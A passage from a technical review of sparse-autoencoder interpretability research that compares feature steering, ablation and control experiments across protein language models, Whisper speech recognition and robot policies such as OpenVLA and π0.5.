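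Few of these sequences seem likely to fold well. ESMFold's confidence in the overall structure, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged below 0.4 at every setting. In related experiments that steered without an SAE, Hinjos and Urcelay traced this problem to the rewriting of residues. Resampling natural proteins without steering lowered their average confidence from between 0.37 and 0.65 to between 0.23 and 0.32. Confidence held up only when the procedure rewrote at most about 15 per cent of the residues, and steering then had little effect. A poor fold is therefore only weak evidence against a feature, though it is a serious obstacle to designing proteins this way.

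*Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* applies steering to enzymes. It selects features that may matter for an enzyme's activity, tests them by intervention, and then clamps or ablates the important ones while the model generates sequences. This raised the enzymes' predicted activity. However, a sequence can score well for reasons unrelated to real activity, especially if it is unlike the proteins the predictor was trained on.

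No one appears to have published a laboratory test of a protein designed by steering SAE features. The evidence so far consists of predicted probabilities, pattern matches, predicted structures and predicted activity. Zinc fingers would be a practical place to start, because many are short enough to synthesise chemically and laboratories can measure zinc binding directly. The test would need controls: sequences generated by the unsteered model and by steering random features.

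### False speech detections in Whisper

Steering has a more immediate use in speech recognition. Whisper sometimes produces fluent text for recordings in which nobody speaks, an error called hallucination. Aparin and colleagues used steering to try to reduce this error in Whisper-small. They counted a recording without speech as a false detection if the model assigned a probability below 0.5 to the absence of speech.

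To choose features, they trained a linear classifier to predict false detections from the SAE's features, and took the 100 features with the largest weights, positive or negative. At every frame, they lowered the features that pointed towards a false detection and raised those that pointed away from it, all by the same amount α. They then passed the decoded result to the rest of the network:

x_new = x̂ + α (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + s₁₀₀d₁₀₀)

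Each s is 1 or −1. They did not add the reconstruction error back, whereas the protein studies did. For comparison, they also tested an ordinary steering vector, the normalised difference between the average activations for recordings with and without false detections. The table gives the share of false detections in three collections of noises and other sounds, and the word error rate (WER) on clean speech.

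| Edit | WER, clean speech | False detections, WHAM | False detections, Musan | False detections, FSD50K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE inserted, no steering | 5.2% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Steering vector, α = 3 | 5.3% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| SAE steering, α = 1 | 5.5% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| SAE steering, α = 3 | 98.4% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With α = 1, the average share of false detections fell from 0.37 to 0.11 by the group's count, while the word error rate rose from 5.1 per cent for Whisper without an SAE to 5.5 per cent. Tripling α removed almost all false detections but made Whisper useless, with nearly as many errors as words.

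Some of the improvement came from the SAE's reconstruction rather than from steering. The WER in the table's first row was measured with the SAE inserted, but the false detections in that row match those listed in a separate comparison for Whisper without an SAE. In that comparison, inserting the SAE without steering lowered the false-detection share on WHAM from 0.51 to 0.36, and the average over the three collections from 0.37 to 0.30. Aparin and colleagues say that this needs further study. Steering accounts for the remaining fall from 0.30 to 0.12 (the average of the table's rounded figures), which is still large.

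The steering vector lowered the average only to 0.22, though it raised the WER slightly less. At 3, the highest strength tested, false detections were still falling and the WER had barely changed, so a stronger vector might have narrowed the gap. Changing only the top-ranked SAE feature had little effect. Changing ten features at α = 3 gave an average of 0.19 and a WER of 5.4 per cent, close to the steering vector's result. The success therefore depends on many features together, and the experiment does not test whether any single feature's label is accurate.

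Whisper's no-speech probability is also an indirect measure of invented words, because Whisper can write text even when this probability is above 0.5. The classifier used to choose the features had learned to predict the same probability, so the experiment mainly shows that steering can change this probability without much harm to the transcription of clean English.

### SAE steering against direct steering

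In a larger study from June 2026, Aparin and colleagues used a broader definition of hallucination and tested both Whisper-small and the much larger Whisper large-v3. Whisper normally discards a segment if its no-speech probability is high and the average log-probability of its text is low. The researchers counted a recording without speech as a hallucination if the no-speech probability was below 0.6 or the average log-probability was above −1, or a typical token probability of about 37 per cent. By this definition, the small model hallucinated on 73 per cent of 26,963 test recordings and the large one on 87 per cent.

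For direct steering, the group again subtracted the average activation for hallucinations from the average for other recordings without speech, and added a multiple of the difference at every frame. For SAE steering, they again ranked features with a classifier, but changed only 25 in the small model and 10 in the large one. They also scaled each change by the feature's average strength m:

x_new = x̂ + α (s₁m₁d₁ + s₂m₂d₂ + …)

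This keeps the edit from overwhelming features that are normally weak. They also tried multiplying the strengths, which worked less well when they steered only a few features.

They chose the settings on separate recordings without speech, while also checking the error rates on speech. The table gives the main results. The Chinese column uses the character error rate, which is like the WER but counts characters instead of words.

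| Model and edit | Hallucinations | WER, clean English | WER, harder English | Errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no steering | 72.6% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 27.0% |
| Small, direct, layer 12 | 65.6% | 3.5% | 8.8% | 33.0% |
| Small, direct, layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.6% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 39.7% |
| Small, SAE, layer 11 | 38.1% | 4.1% | 9.1% | 35.7% |
| Small, SAE, layer 12 | 14.1% | 4.5% | 11.3% | 93.0% |
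| Large, no steering | 86.9% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Large, direct, layer 32 | 82.4% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 14.2% |
| Large, SAE, layer 32 | 29.0% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
| Large, SAE, layers 26 and 32 | 27.3% | 3.7% | 7.6% | 66.2% |

SAE steering did much better than direct steering at the last encoder layer of both models. In the small model, SAE steering at layer 11 also left slightly fewer hallucinations than direct steering at three layers, and made fewer errors on all three kinds of speech.

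This does not establish that sparse features are the reason. SAE steering also adds one fixed vector, because everything after x̂ in its formula is the same at every frame. It differs from the other method in finding that vector with a classifier rather than a difference of averages, and in replacing the original activation x with the reconstruction x̂. Adding the SAE's vector to x instead would separate the effect of the vector from that of the reconstruction. A vector from a classifier trained directly on the activations would be a fairer baseline than the difference of averages.

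Keeping x might also help with Chinese, where the side effects were worst. At the last layer of the small model, SAE steering raised the character error rate from 27 to 93 per cent. Aparin and colleagues attribute part of the damage to the SAE itself, which had no Chinese speech in its training data. Inserting the SAE without steering raised the rate to 36 per cent, averaged over the layers. But steering caused most of the increase at the last layer, so the steering vector must also disturb something that Whisper needs for Chinese, which tests on English alone would not have shown.

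The choice of layer matters just as much. The same settings at the first layer of the small model cut hallucinations to 0.9 per cent but raised the word error rate on clean English to 124 per cent, or more errors than words. A low hallucination rate therefore indicates success only if Whisper can still transcribe speech.

Retraining still works better than SAE steering. Calm-Whisper, an earlier method, retrains the few components of the large model's text decoder that contribute most to hallucinations. On a collection of city sounds, it lowered the hallucination rate from 96 to 15.5 per cent, with a WER of 2.2 per cent on clean English. SAE steering lowered the rate to 30.7 per cent at one layer and 19.9 per cent at two, with WERs of 2.4 and 3.7 per cent. Switching off the decoder components that Calm-Whisper retrains gave a rate of 24.1 per cent and a WER of 3.6 per cent, so SAE steering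 is competitive mainly with other methods that need no retraining. Its success still supports the group's conclusion that hallucinations are partly detectable in the encoder, before Whisper produces any text.

The new definition still relies on Whisper's own scores. It also counts some correct transcripts as hallucinations, because the group left recordings with voices in one of the test collections. This probably matters little, since the rate for the small model without steering was almost the same after filtering (81 per cent, compared with 82). Counting the words that Whisper writes for recordings known to contain no speech would measure invented text directly.

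## Intervening in robot policies

An intervention in a protein or speech model changes one output, which researchers can compare with the model's normal output for the same input. With a robot policy, they can make this comparison only for the first action. If an edit moves the arm a centimetre to the left, the next camera image changes, and so do all the activations that the policy computes from it. After a few seconds of editing, the robot's behaviour therefore reflects both what the feature does at each step and the effects of having moved the robot somewhere unusual.

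Task completion, the usual measure, is also little evidence of what a feature means. If a robot no longer picks up a bowl after someone ablates a feature labelled "grasp", the feature may have made the gripper close. But the robot would also fail if the feature had controlled the arm's height, or if removing it made the arm shake.

Jin and colleagues tested how much the timing and length of an edit matter. They ablated a high-ranking feature in the last layer of π0.5's action expert on 12 LIBERO tasks, using starting positions from which the unmodified policy had succeeded. When they ablated the feature throughout, the policy succeeded in 16.7 per cent of attempts, always failing on ten of the tasks and always succeeding on the other two. The success rate was 58.3 per cent when they ablated the feature only for 30 steps around its period of greatest activity earlier in the task, 71.1 per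 cent for the last 30 steps before the expected finish, and 83.9 per cent for the last 10. When they ablated a random feature for the last 30 steps, the success rate was 91.7 per cent.

### Steering one feature throughout a task

Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 by adding a feature's direction d to the activation x of every token in a backbone layer:

x_new = x + α d

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. Unlike ablation, this intervention also has an effect where the feature is normally off. The interventions started at the tenth time step and continued to the end, and the policy received a new camera image after every five actions.

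One of the features they steered is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp, and grows stronger as the object moves to the centre of the wrist camera's view. In three tasks, steering with this feature made the robot approach the right object and then hover above it instead of picking it up. They also steered the feature that is active while the robot carries an object. This made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, which was a plate in two tasks and a basket in the third. In the basket task, the arm hit the basket and pushed it aside.

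These results are more informative than a lower success rate alone, because each feature's label predicted a particular kind of failure. General damage to the policy would be unlikely to make the robot go to the right destination with an empty gripper. However, Swann and colleagues illustrate the effects with trajectories and videos of a few tasks, which show that the effects exist but not how reliable they are.

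The two features are also favourable examples. Swann and colleagues found that many features with clear activation patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when steered. They suggest this may be because later layers transform the added direction in complicated ways, and because a feature can accompany an event without helping to cause it. Steering with memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes seemed to bring back a memorised movement.

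The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reports no tests on a real robot. According to Grant and colleagues, the later conference version uses SAE features to steer which object π0.5 chooses on a real robot when the instruction is empty. This is an easier test than overriding an instruction, because the policy is less biased toward a particular object when it has no instruction.

### Ablating features one at a time

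Jin and colleagues ablated features in OpenVLA and π0.5, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error. They compared their event-based ranking of features with two rankings by average strength, one near events and one over the whole task, and with a random choice among live features. They switched off the top five features for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5, one at a time, for whole rollouts. The table gives the average success rate on LIBERO.

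| Network | Layer | No ablation | Ranked by events | Strongest near events | Strongest overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, backbone | 0 | 96.8% | 94.7% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| π0.5, backbone | 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, backbone | 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, backbone | 16 | 96.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
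| π0.5, action expert | 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5, action expert | 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5, action expert | 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, ablating a feature chosen by event ranking lowered the success rate by 19.2 percentage points on average, with the top three features accounting for almost all of the drop. Ablating one of the strongest features lowered the success rate by about 4 points, and ablating a random feature did not lower it.

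In π0.5's action expert, ablating almost any high-ranking feature stopped the policy from working, whichever ranking selected it. Jin and colleagues conclude that the expert is sensitive to many changes, and not specifically to the removal of event features. One reason may be the size of the edit, since removing a stronger feature changes the activation more. In the expert, the event ranking shared about 44 per cent of its top features with the rankings by strength, compared with 5 per cent in OpenVLA.

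The random features may also have had all-or-nothing effects. Each entry in the paper's detailed results is an average over four random features, one for each group of tasks. Five of the 12 entries for the expert show drops of 21 to 25 points, and the other seven show almost no change. If one of the four features had stopped the policy completely and the other three had done nothing, the average would have dropped by about 24 points.

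Jin and colleagues also tested, on the expert's last layer, whether the effect of an edit depends on the feature's direction or only on the size of the edit. They reduced the top event feature to 60 per cent of its strength, then moved the activation by the same distance along other directions. Success fell from 99 per cent to 77 per cent with the SAE feature, 79.5 per cent with a principal component (a direction along which the activations vary a lot), 83 per cent with a single coordinate and 89 per cent with a random direction. The SAE feature's direction therefore matters, but a principal component, which can be found without an SAE, did nearly as much damage. The same test on OpenVLA produced no clear change with any direction.

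### Why the backbone hardly reacts

Single features may matter little in π0.5's backbone because many of them carry overlapping information. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active features at once from layer 0, the success rate fell to between 53 and 77 per cent on three groups of tasks and to 8 per cent on the fourth, LIBERO-Goal. Doing the same at layer 16, after the action expert has read most of the backbone, had almost no effect.

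Performance on LIBERO-Goal may have dropped most because all its tasks take place in the same scene, so the policy needs the instruction to identify the task. In a separate test, Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 no instruction, and it succeeded in only 6 per cent of attempts on these tasks. When they still gave no instruction but replaced the backbone's activations with ones recorded while the policy had it, success rose to 80 per cent. The backbone's activations as a whole therefore strongly affect success, even though removing a single feature rarely does.

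Grant and colleagues also ablated single features in five policies. They chose features that were more active in tasks involving a certain concept, such as an object or kind of motion, than in other tasks. Ablation had no effect on success in 28 per cent of concept-task pairs for SmolVLA, 54 per cent for π0.5, 59 per cent for GR00T, 82 per cent for X-VLA and 92 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT. But in most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40 per cent of ablations lowered success by 50 points or more, so moderate effects were uncommon there.

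Grant and colleagues attribute the missing effects to redundancy, where several features represent the same concept. But ablating a feature also has no effect while the feature is inactive, and a robot may not need the concept for a particular task. Ablating groups of features for the same concept would help separate these explanations. If redundancy is the cause, ablating the group should have a much larger effect than the separate ablations would suggest.

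### Measuring the movement itself

An edit can change how a robot completes a task without changing its success rate. On one group of tasks, Jin and colleagues compared the path of the robot's hand under OpenVLA with and without an ablation, counting only attempts in which both versions succeeded. Ablating event features shifted the path by 4.5 centimetres on average, compared with 1.8 centimetres for random features.

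They also tried to control how high π0.5 lifts a bowl by scaling features in layer 5 of the action expert. On each of two tasks, they tested three ranked features and three random ones. Multiplying one feature's strength by 1.5 made π0.5 lift the bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on one task, and scaling another made it lift the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher on the other, with no failures in either case. The 6.1-centimetre increase came from one of the random features, so its ranking had not indicated that it would affect lift.

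Choosing the best of several features after seeing the results probably exaggerates the effect. Jin and colleagues ran a follow-up with different SAEs and features, on starting positions they had not used before. They raised a bowl by only 0.9 centimetres at the same scale, and by 0.6 centimetres when they doubled the feature's strength. A feature chosen for lifting a milk carton did no better than a random one.

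The feature from the follow-up could adjust a lift that the policy was already making, but it didn't make the policy start one. When Jin and colleagues gave the policy an unrelated instruction, it still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 attempts, and amplifying the feature lowered the average lift by about 4 centimetres.

Steering the direction of movement has worked better. Ahmed and colleagues clamped named features in OpenVLA, fixing each at a multiple of its highest recorded strength throughout the rollout. They then measured the share of steps in which the robot moved in the way the feature's name described. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, that share rose from 0–25 per cent to 92–100 per cent. Random features set to equal strength did not steer the arm.

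This is the clearest evidence that single features in a robot policy can cause the movements they are named for. The test measures movement directly at each step, which is much easier to interpret than task success. But because clamping also turns a feature on when it would normally be off, the test shows only that the feature can cause a movement, not that the policy normally depends on it. It covers only features named for upcoming actions, such as "the arm goes down next", and not those named for the state of the scene, such as "the bowl is grasped".

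Jin and colleagues also scaled features in π0.5 while it controlled a real robot instructed to move towards either red or yellow chips. In the last layer of the action expert, stronger suppression left the hand farther from the chips named in the instruction, while the effects at earlier layers were less consistent. They limited the strength of the edits because overly strong ones could cause large, dangerous movements. The edits affected how closely the robot followed the instruction but did not reliably control which colour it approached.

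### Transplanting activations from another task

Grant and colleagues asked whether a policy's activations represent a task, such as "pick up the soup", or only the path the arm took when it last did that task. It is hard to tell these apart by changing one feature, because each object usually appears in the same position in the training data, so they transplanted whole activations instead.

π0.5's activations were first recorded while it successfully carried out task A. It then started task B in a different scene. At every time step, the recorded activations replaced its own in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at all 50 positions in the action chunk. The backbone still received the camera images and the instruction for task B.

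To see which task the robot followed, they compared each action with the action recorded in task A and the one the policy normally takes in task B:

Δ = cos(new action, action in A) − cos(new action, action in B)

A Δ above 0.05 counts as following task A, and a Δ below −0.05 counts as following task B. Steps between these limits count as ties and are excluded. The formula counts time steps, although the paper also describes the result as a share of episodes.

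| Policy | Episodes | Followed task A | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |

π0.5 almost always repeated the old movement, reaching for places where the objects of task A had been. As a control, Grant and colleagues replaced the activations with random vectors of the same length. The policy then followed task A about as often as chance would predict, so the contents of the transplant mattered, not just its size. The result also held when they fine-tuned the policy on a tenth of the data.

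The figures for the other policies are harder to interpret. For X-VLA, 60 per cent of the steps were ties, so the 99.8 per cent figure covers only the other 40 per cent. GR00T's result falls from 57.0 to 6.7 per cent when hand velocity is measured instead of the action. In SmolVLA, the transplant replaced the output of only one component in each layer, so more of the current scene's information remained.

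Grant and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a real UR10e robot arm. The two tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. With activations from the stacking task, the robot tried to stack the blocks in all 26 attempts, even though the instruction was to move the toy. The reverse transplant worked in 18 of 26 attempts. The robot never did the wrong task without a transplant, and did it once in 48 attempts with random vectors.

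They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. With the transplant, the robot went to the old position in all 50 attempts and closed its gripper on nothing, or on the wrong block if one was there. Without the transplant, the robot went to the object's new position.

### What the transplant establishes

Grant and colleagues conclude that policies learn movements tied to fixed places in the workspace. For π0.5, however, much of the result follows from making the transplant at layer 17, the last of the expert's 18 layers (numbered from 0). After that layer, only a final calculation turns the activations into a movement. Because the transplant overwrites all the action positions there, the current camera image cannot affect that calculation.

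The expert's action chunk is the sum of its starting noise and a series of small steps, and the transplant determines the steps. On the real arm, Grant and colleagues also reused the starting noise from the recorded task, so both parts of the sum came from the recording. The robot should then roughly repeat the recorded movement wherever the object is. The 18 successes in 26 attempts suggest that the replay was imperfect, but the 50 trials with moved objects still provide little evidence about how the policy normally finds an object.

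Without a transplant, however, the same policy followed the object to its new position, so at least for this task it must have used the camera image before the last two layers. Transplanting into an earlier layer would better test whether the policy can adapt an old plan to a new position, because later layers could still use the current scene. Grant and colleagues also report that halving the strength of the transplant did not change the result. That would be stronger evidence if the other half of the activation came from the current scene.

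There is also evidence, not based on transplanting activations, that many policies depend on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which OpenVLA and π0 failed every LIBERO task when objects were moved slightly, while π0.5 succeeded in at most 38 per cent of attempts. They also cite Li's finding that π0 associates the names of objects with the places where they appeared in demonstrations.

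### Objects and places

A feature named for an object may instead encode a location. Suppose the soup can is always on the left of the table in the training data. A feature that encodes "soup can" and one that encodes "reach to the left" will be active in the same episodes, and a person watching the videos could give both the same name. Steering might not distinguish them either, because steering with either feature could make the robot reach for the can.

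To tell whether the feature represents the can or its original position on the left, researchers have to move the can. If the feature represents the can, it should stay active when the can is on the right, and steering with it should send the robot there. If it represents the position, steering should send the robot to the empty spot on the left. Tests on new starting positions help only if the objects move far enough for the two predictions to differ.

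The risk is probably greatest in the last layers of the action expert, which have to specify where the arm should go. Some backbone features seem to follow objects, such as the one Ahmed and colleagues found for image patches showing the basket. Swann and colleagues found hovering and carrying features in tasks with different destinations and target objects, so a single fixed place probably doesn't explain them. But each object may still have been in its usual position. Moving the object during steering would show whether the robot follows it.

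### Steering without an SAE

Researchers can also steer robots with vectors that do not come from an SAE. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) takes the vectors that a transformer's feed-forward layers add to the residual stream, picks those close to the model's vectors for words about speed or direction, and strengthens them while the policy runs. This changed the behaviour of OpenVLA and π0 in simulation and on a real UR5 arm, without further training.

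The method needs no dictionary and its vectors come with names, but it can only find quantities whose directions resemble those of words. Jin and colleagues tried this method on the coloured chips without success. Speed may be easier to steer than colour because many different changes can make an arm move faster or slower, whereas choosing a colour requires the policy to connect the edit with a particular object.

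Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) instead use linear probes, simple classifiers or predictors that learn from labelled activations. According to Grant and colleagues, their method makes the smallest change that brings a probe's reading to the desired value, and it can alter both π0.5's grasp and its choice of object on a real robot. In the simplest case, a probe with weights w and bias b gives the reading r = w · x + b. To change the reading to r*, one sets

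x_new = x + (r* − r) w ÷ ‖w‖²

For example, with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the reading is 7. Raising it to 12 requires adding (0.6, 0.8) to x. If the reading is already 12, the method adds nothing. This suits a robot better than adding the same vector every time, because the correction shrinks as the reading approaches the target. However, the method requires labels for whatever the researcher wants to control.

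Grant and colleagues also restored missing instructions by adding directions to the backbone at the positions the instruction would normally occupy. This made policies choose the right goal in four of the five architectures, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone and action expert. They also cite work by Miao and colleagues, who raised the success rates of three policies by moving one layer's activations towards those of successful rollouts. Neither approach needs a separate feature for each concept.

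*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* uses multi-dimensional blocks. These offer a compromise between a learned dictionary and control over a continuous quantity, because a researcher can change a block's value without changing how strongly the block is present. For example, if a block of two numbers represented the angle of a wrist, turning the wrist from 30 to 90 degrees would mean changing the numbers from (0.87, 0.50) to (0, 1). Ordinary SAEs still steered better on some of the study's measures.

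## Controls: untrained models, repeated training, other models and unseen data

A feature can have a convincing label, and even steer a network, without reflecting anything the network learned. It may reflect a pattern already in the input, or an accident of how one SAE divided up the activations. Controls change one part of an experiment, such as the network's weights or the SAE's initialisation, and check whether the finding still holds.

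### Untrained networks

Researchers can test whether features depend on learning by giving a network random weights, recording its activations on the usual inputs, and then training an SAE and naming its features the same way as for the trained network. Features that still get names are not evidence of anything the network learned.

Simon and Zou did this with their shuffled copy of ESM-2. None of its features matched a Swiss-Prot label, but hundreds corresponded closely to single amino acids. A protein language model begins by giving each amino acid its own vector, and even random layers pass that vector on in some form, so a feature for glycine is not evidence of learning. The result also suggests that responding to cysteine is not enough for a feature to match the label "disulfide bond", since some of the hundreds of features probably responded to cysteine and none matched the label.

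The contrast between trained and random networks was much weaker in text models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether marked words in other examples activated the feature. In the larger Pythia models, its judgements were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. They were little better than chance when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, which kept the network from recognising repeated words. The descriptions probably worked for random networks because text already consists of separate, mostly rare words, and random layers preserve enough of this structure for an SAE to find.

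The number of different words that activated a feature did distinguish the two kinds of network. Heap and colleagues measured it by entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the feature's total activation that fall on each word. A feature for one word has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones.

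The protein and text results are compatible because the tests differ. Most Swiss-Prot labels depend on many residues together, whereas a language model can describe any pattern, however simple. Simon and Zou appear to have run the untrained-network control only on database labels, not on the descriptions that Claude wrote. The geometric labels of Setlur and colleagues need the same control. Their measurements include the mix of nearby amino acids, so they could probably predict a glycine feature from an untrained network better than chance.

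For robots, Ahmed and colleagues trained an SAE on an untrained copy of OpenVLA and named none of its features, so the camera image alone is not enough to produce the features they named in the trained model. But OpenVLA's language model and image encoder had already been trained on text and pictures before the robot training. Training an SAE on a copy that keeps this earlier training but has no robot training would show which named features depend on the robot demonstrations.

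No one appears to have trained an SAE on an untrained Whisper or HuBERT. Random layers would still pass on differences in loudness and pitch, so features for silence or the start of speech might well appear in an untrained network. This control matters most for the early layers, where some of the features for laughter and whispering were found using clip labels.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

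Researchers can also apply their naming rule to directions that did not come from an SAE. In Ahmed and colleagues' OpenVLA tests, no neuron, single coordinate or random direction kept a name. The SAE's advantage was smaller in policies with a separate action expert. The table shows how many of 74 concepts kept a name in the action expert of LingBot-VLA, a policy that controls two robot arms.

| Directions | Lifting a pot | Pressing a bell |
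|---|---|---|
| SAE features, first and second training run | 37 and 39 | 16 and 23 |
| Single coordinates, rising and falling | 29 and 22 | 12 and 14 |
| Random directions | 14 | 12 |
| SAE features with shuffled labels | 0 | 0 |

For the bell, the first SAE named only two more concepts than falling coordinates did. Random directions probably do so well because much of an expert's activity follows the movement it is about to output. In π0.5 on a physical robot, 57 to 59 per cent of the variance at the expert's last step copies the action, so even a random direction picks up part of it. The problem is worst for concepts that are true at every action token, such as an open hand. On one task, 3,231 random directions kept names for such concepts, compared with 61 SAE features, so these names provide almost no support for the SAE.

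Shuffling tests whether a feature could match a label by chance. Setlur and colleagues moved each feature's active positions to random places in the same protein, kept the number of positions the same, and recomputed the score 100 times. Predictions for single residues then scored about 0.01, but database labels applied to whole proteins had a typical F1 of about 0.5, which is the usual threshold for a match. A threshold therefore means little until researchers have measured the chance score for the same labels and proteins.

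In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on text models but froze either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at their random starting values. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. The milder version is less random than it may seem, since a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, but good scores on these tests evidently do not require a freely learned dictionary.

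Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but they differed in how many true features they recovered. TopK recovered 43 per cent, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. Features may be easier to recover from real networks, where they need not point in random directions. But Aparin and colleagues' speech SAEs and Jin and colleagues' robot SAEs use BatchTopK, and rare events such as a cough or a dropped object are often what researchers most want to find. No one appears to have tried partly random SAEs on protein, speech or robot models.

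### Repeated training

SAE training starts from random weights. If two runs on the same activations produce different features, a researcher who interprets one dictionary may be describing features that appear only in that run.

Aparin and colleagues report that over 50 per cent of their speech features recur in a second run. They compare the inputs on which two features are active:

IoU = inputs where both are on ÷ inputs where at least one is on

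If two features are each on in 100 frames and share 80 of them, their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. A feature recurs if its IoU with some feature of the other dictionary exceeds a threshold. The table shows how many of the 6,144 HuBERT features passed this test in three comparisons.

| HuBERT features compared with | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same layer, second training run | 419 (7%) | 1,768 (29%) | 2,930 (48%) | 4,295 (70%) | 3,164 (51%) |
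| the next layer in this table | 92 (1%) | 258 (4%) | 453 (7%) | 1,466 (24%) | – |
| the same layer of Whisper | 50 (1%) | 95 (2%) | 65 (1%) | 125 (2%) | 180 (3%) |

The headline figure holds for layers 10 and 12 but not for the earlier ones, and these results do not include a second run for Whisper. Dead features cannot match anything, so layer 1 may look less stable than it is if few of its features are live. However, IoU can be high for unrelated features that are nearly always on. Two such features, each on in 90 per cent of recordings, would have an IoU of about 0.81/0.99, or 0.82. This cannot explain many of the matches, because the same rule produced very few between HuBERT and Whisper.

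Results for text models vary just as widely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 per cent of about 131,000 features recurred in a second SAE trained on Llama 3 8B from a different random start. TopK SAEs depended more on the random start than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. They treated two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.04. About 52 per cent of features were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. Longer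 training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent. Removing unstable features did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

When sparse autoencoders were trained repeatedly on an untrained GPT-2, most features did not recur between runs, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Repeating the autoencoder's training can therefore reveal a problem that description scores do not.

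*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used the same cosine threshold and found far less agreement. Only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of features in Gemma 3 and Llama models had a unique match in a second run. Requiring unique matches is unlikely to explain the difference, because Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches when they allowed each feature only one partner. Stability seems to depend heavily on the model and the SAE's settings, so results from text models cannot replace tests on protein models or robot policies.

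Two SAEs can also disagree on every feature and still cover the same part of the activation space. Suppose a network uses a plane within its activations, and one SAE covers it with three directions 120 degrees apart. Any point in the plane is a sum of positive amounts of at most two of them. A second SAE could do equally well with the same three directions turned by 60 degrees. The highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is then 0.5, so no feature counts as recurring. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different runs lay in much the same low-dimensional region. A robot's wrist angle or the pitch of a voice could well cause the same problem, and comparing whole groups of features would then be fairer.

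*Aligned Training* (2026) makes repeated runs agree more by constraining how the encoder and decoder fit together. It measures agreement as the average cosine between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. An average of 0.7 could mean that all features match moderately well, or that half match perfectly and the other half have a cosine of only 0.4. The paper also attributes the apparent stability of an earlier design to runs that shared a starting point, so each repeat needs its own starting weights.

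### Repeated training on robot policies and proteins

Swann and colleagues trained seven SAEs on layer 5 of π0.5's backbone and compared them by eye. They plotted the five strongest features during one episode and found similar activity over time in each SAE. This is encouraging, but it is an easy test, since the strongest features in GPT-2 tended to be the stable ones. Five features from one episode also provide little evidence about the other two thousand.

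Jin and colleagues compared three separately trained SAEs at each of two sites, the last layer of OpenVLA and the last layer of π0.5's action expert. At most two of the top five event features matched between any two runs, although the full rankings of matched features were similar, with correlations of about 0.9. When they ablated the top three features of each π0.5 SAE on 100 new combinations of task and starting position, success fell by 67 to 89 percentage points on average. The large drop for all three SAEs is weak evidence that they had found the same event, because ablating almost any strong feature in the expert stops the policy.

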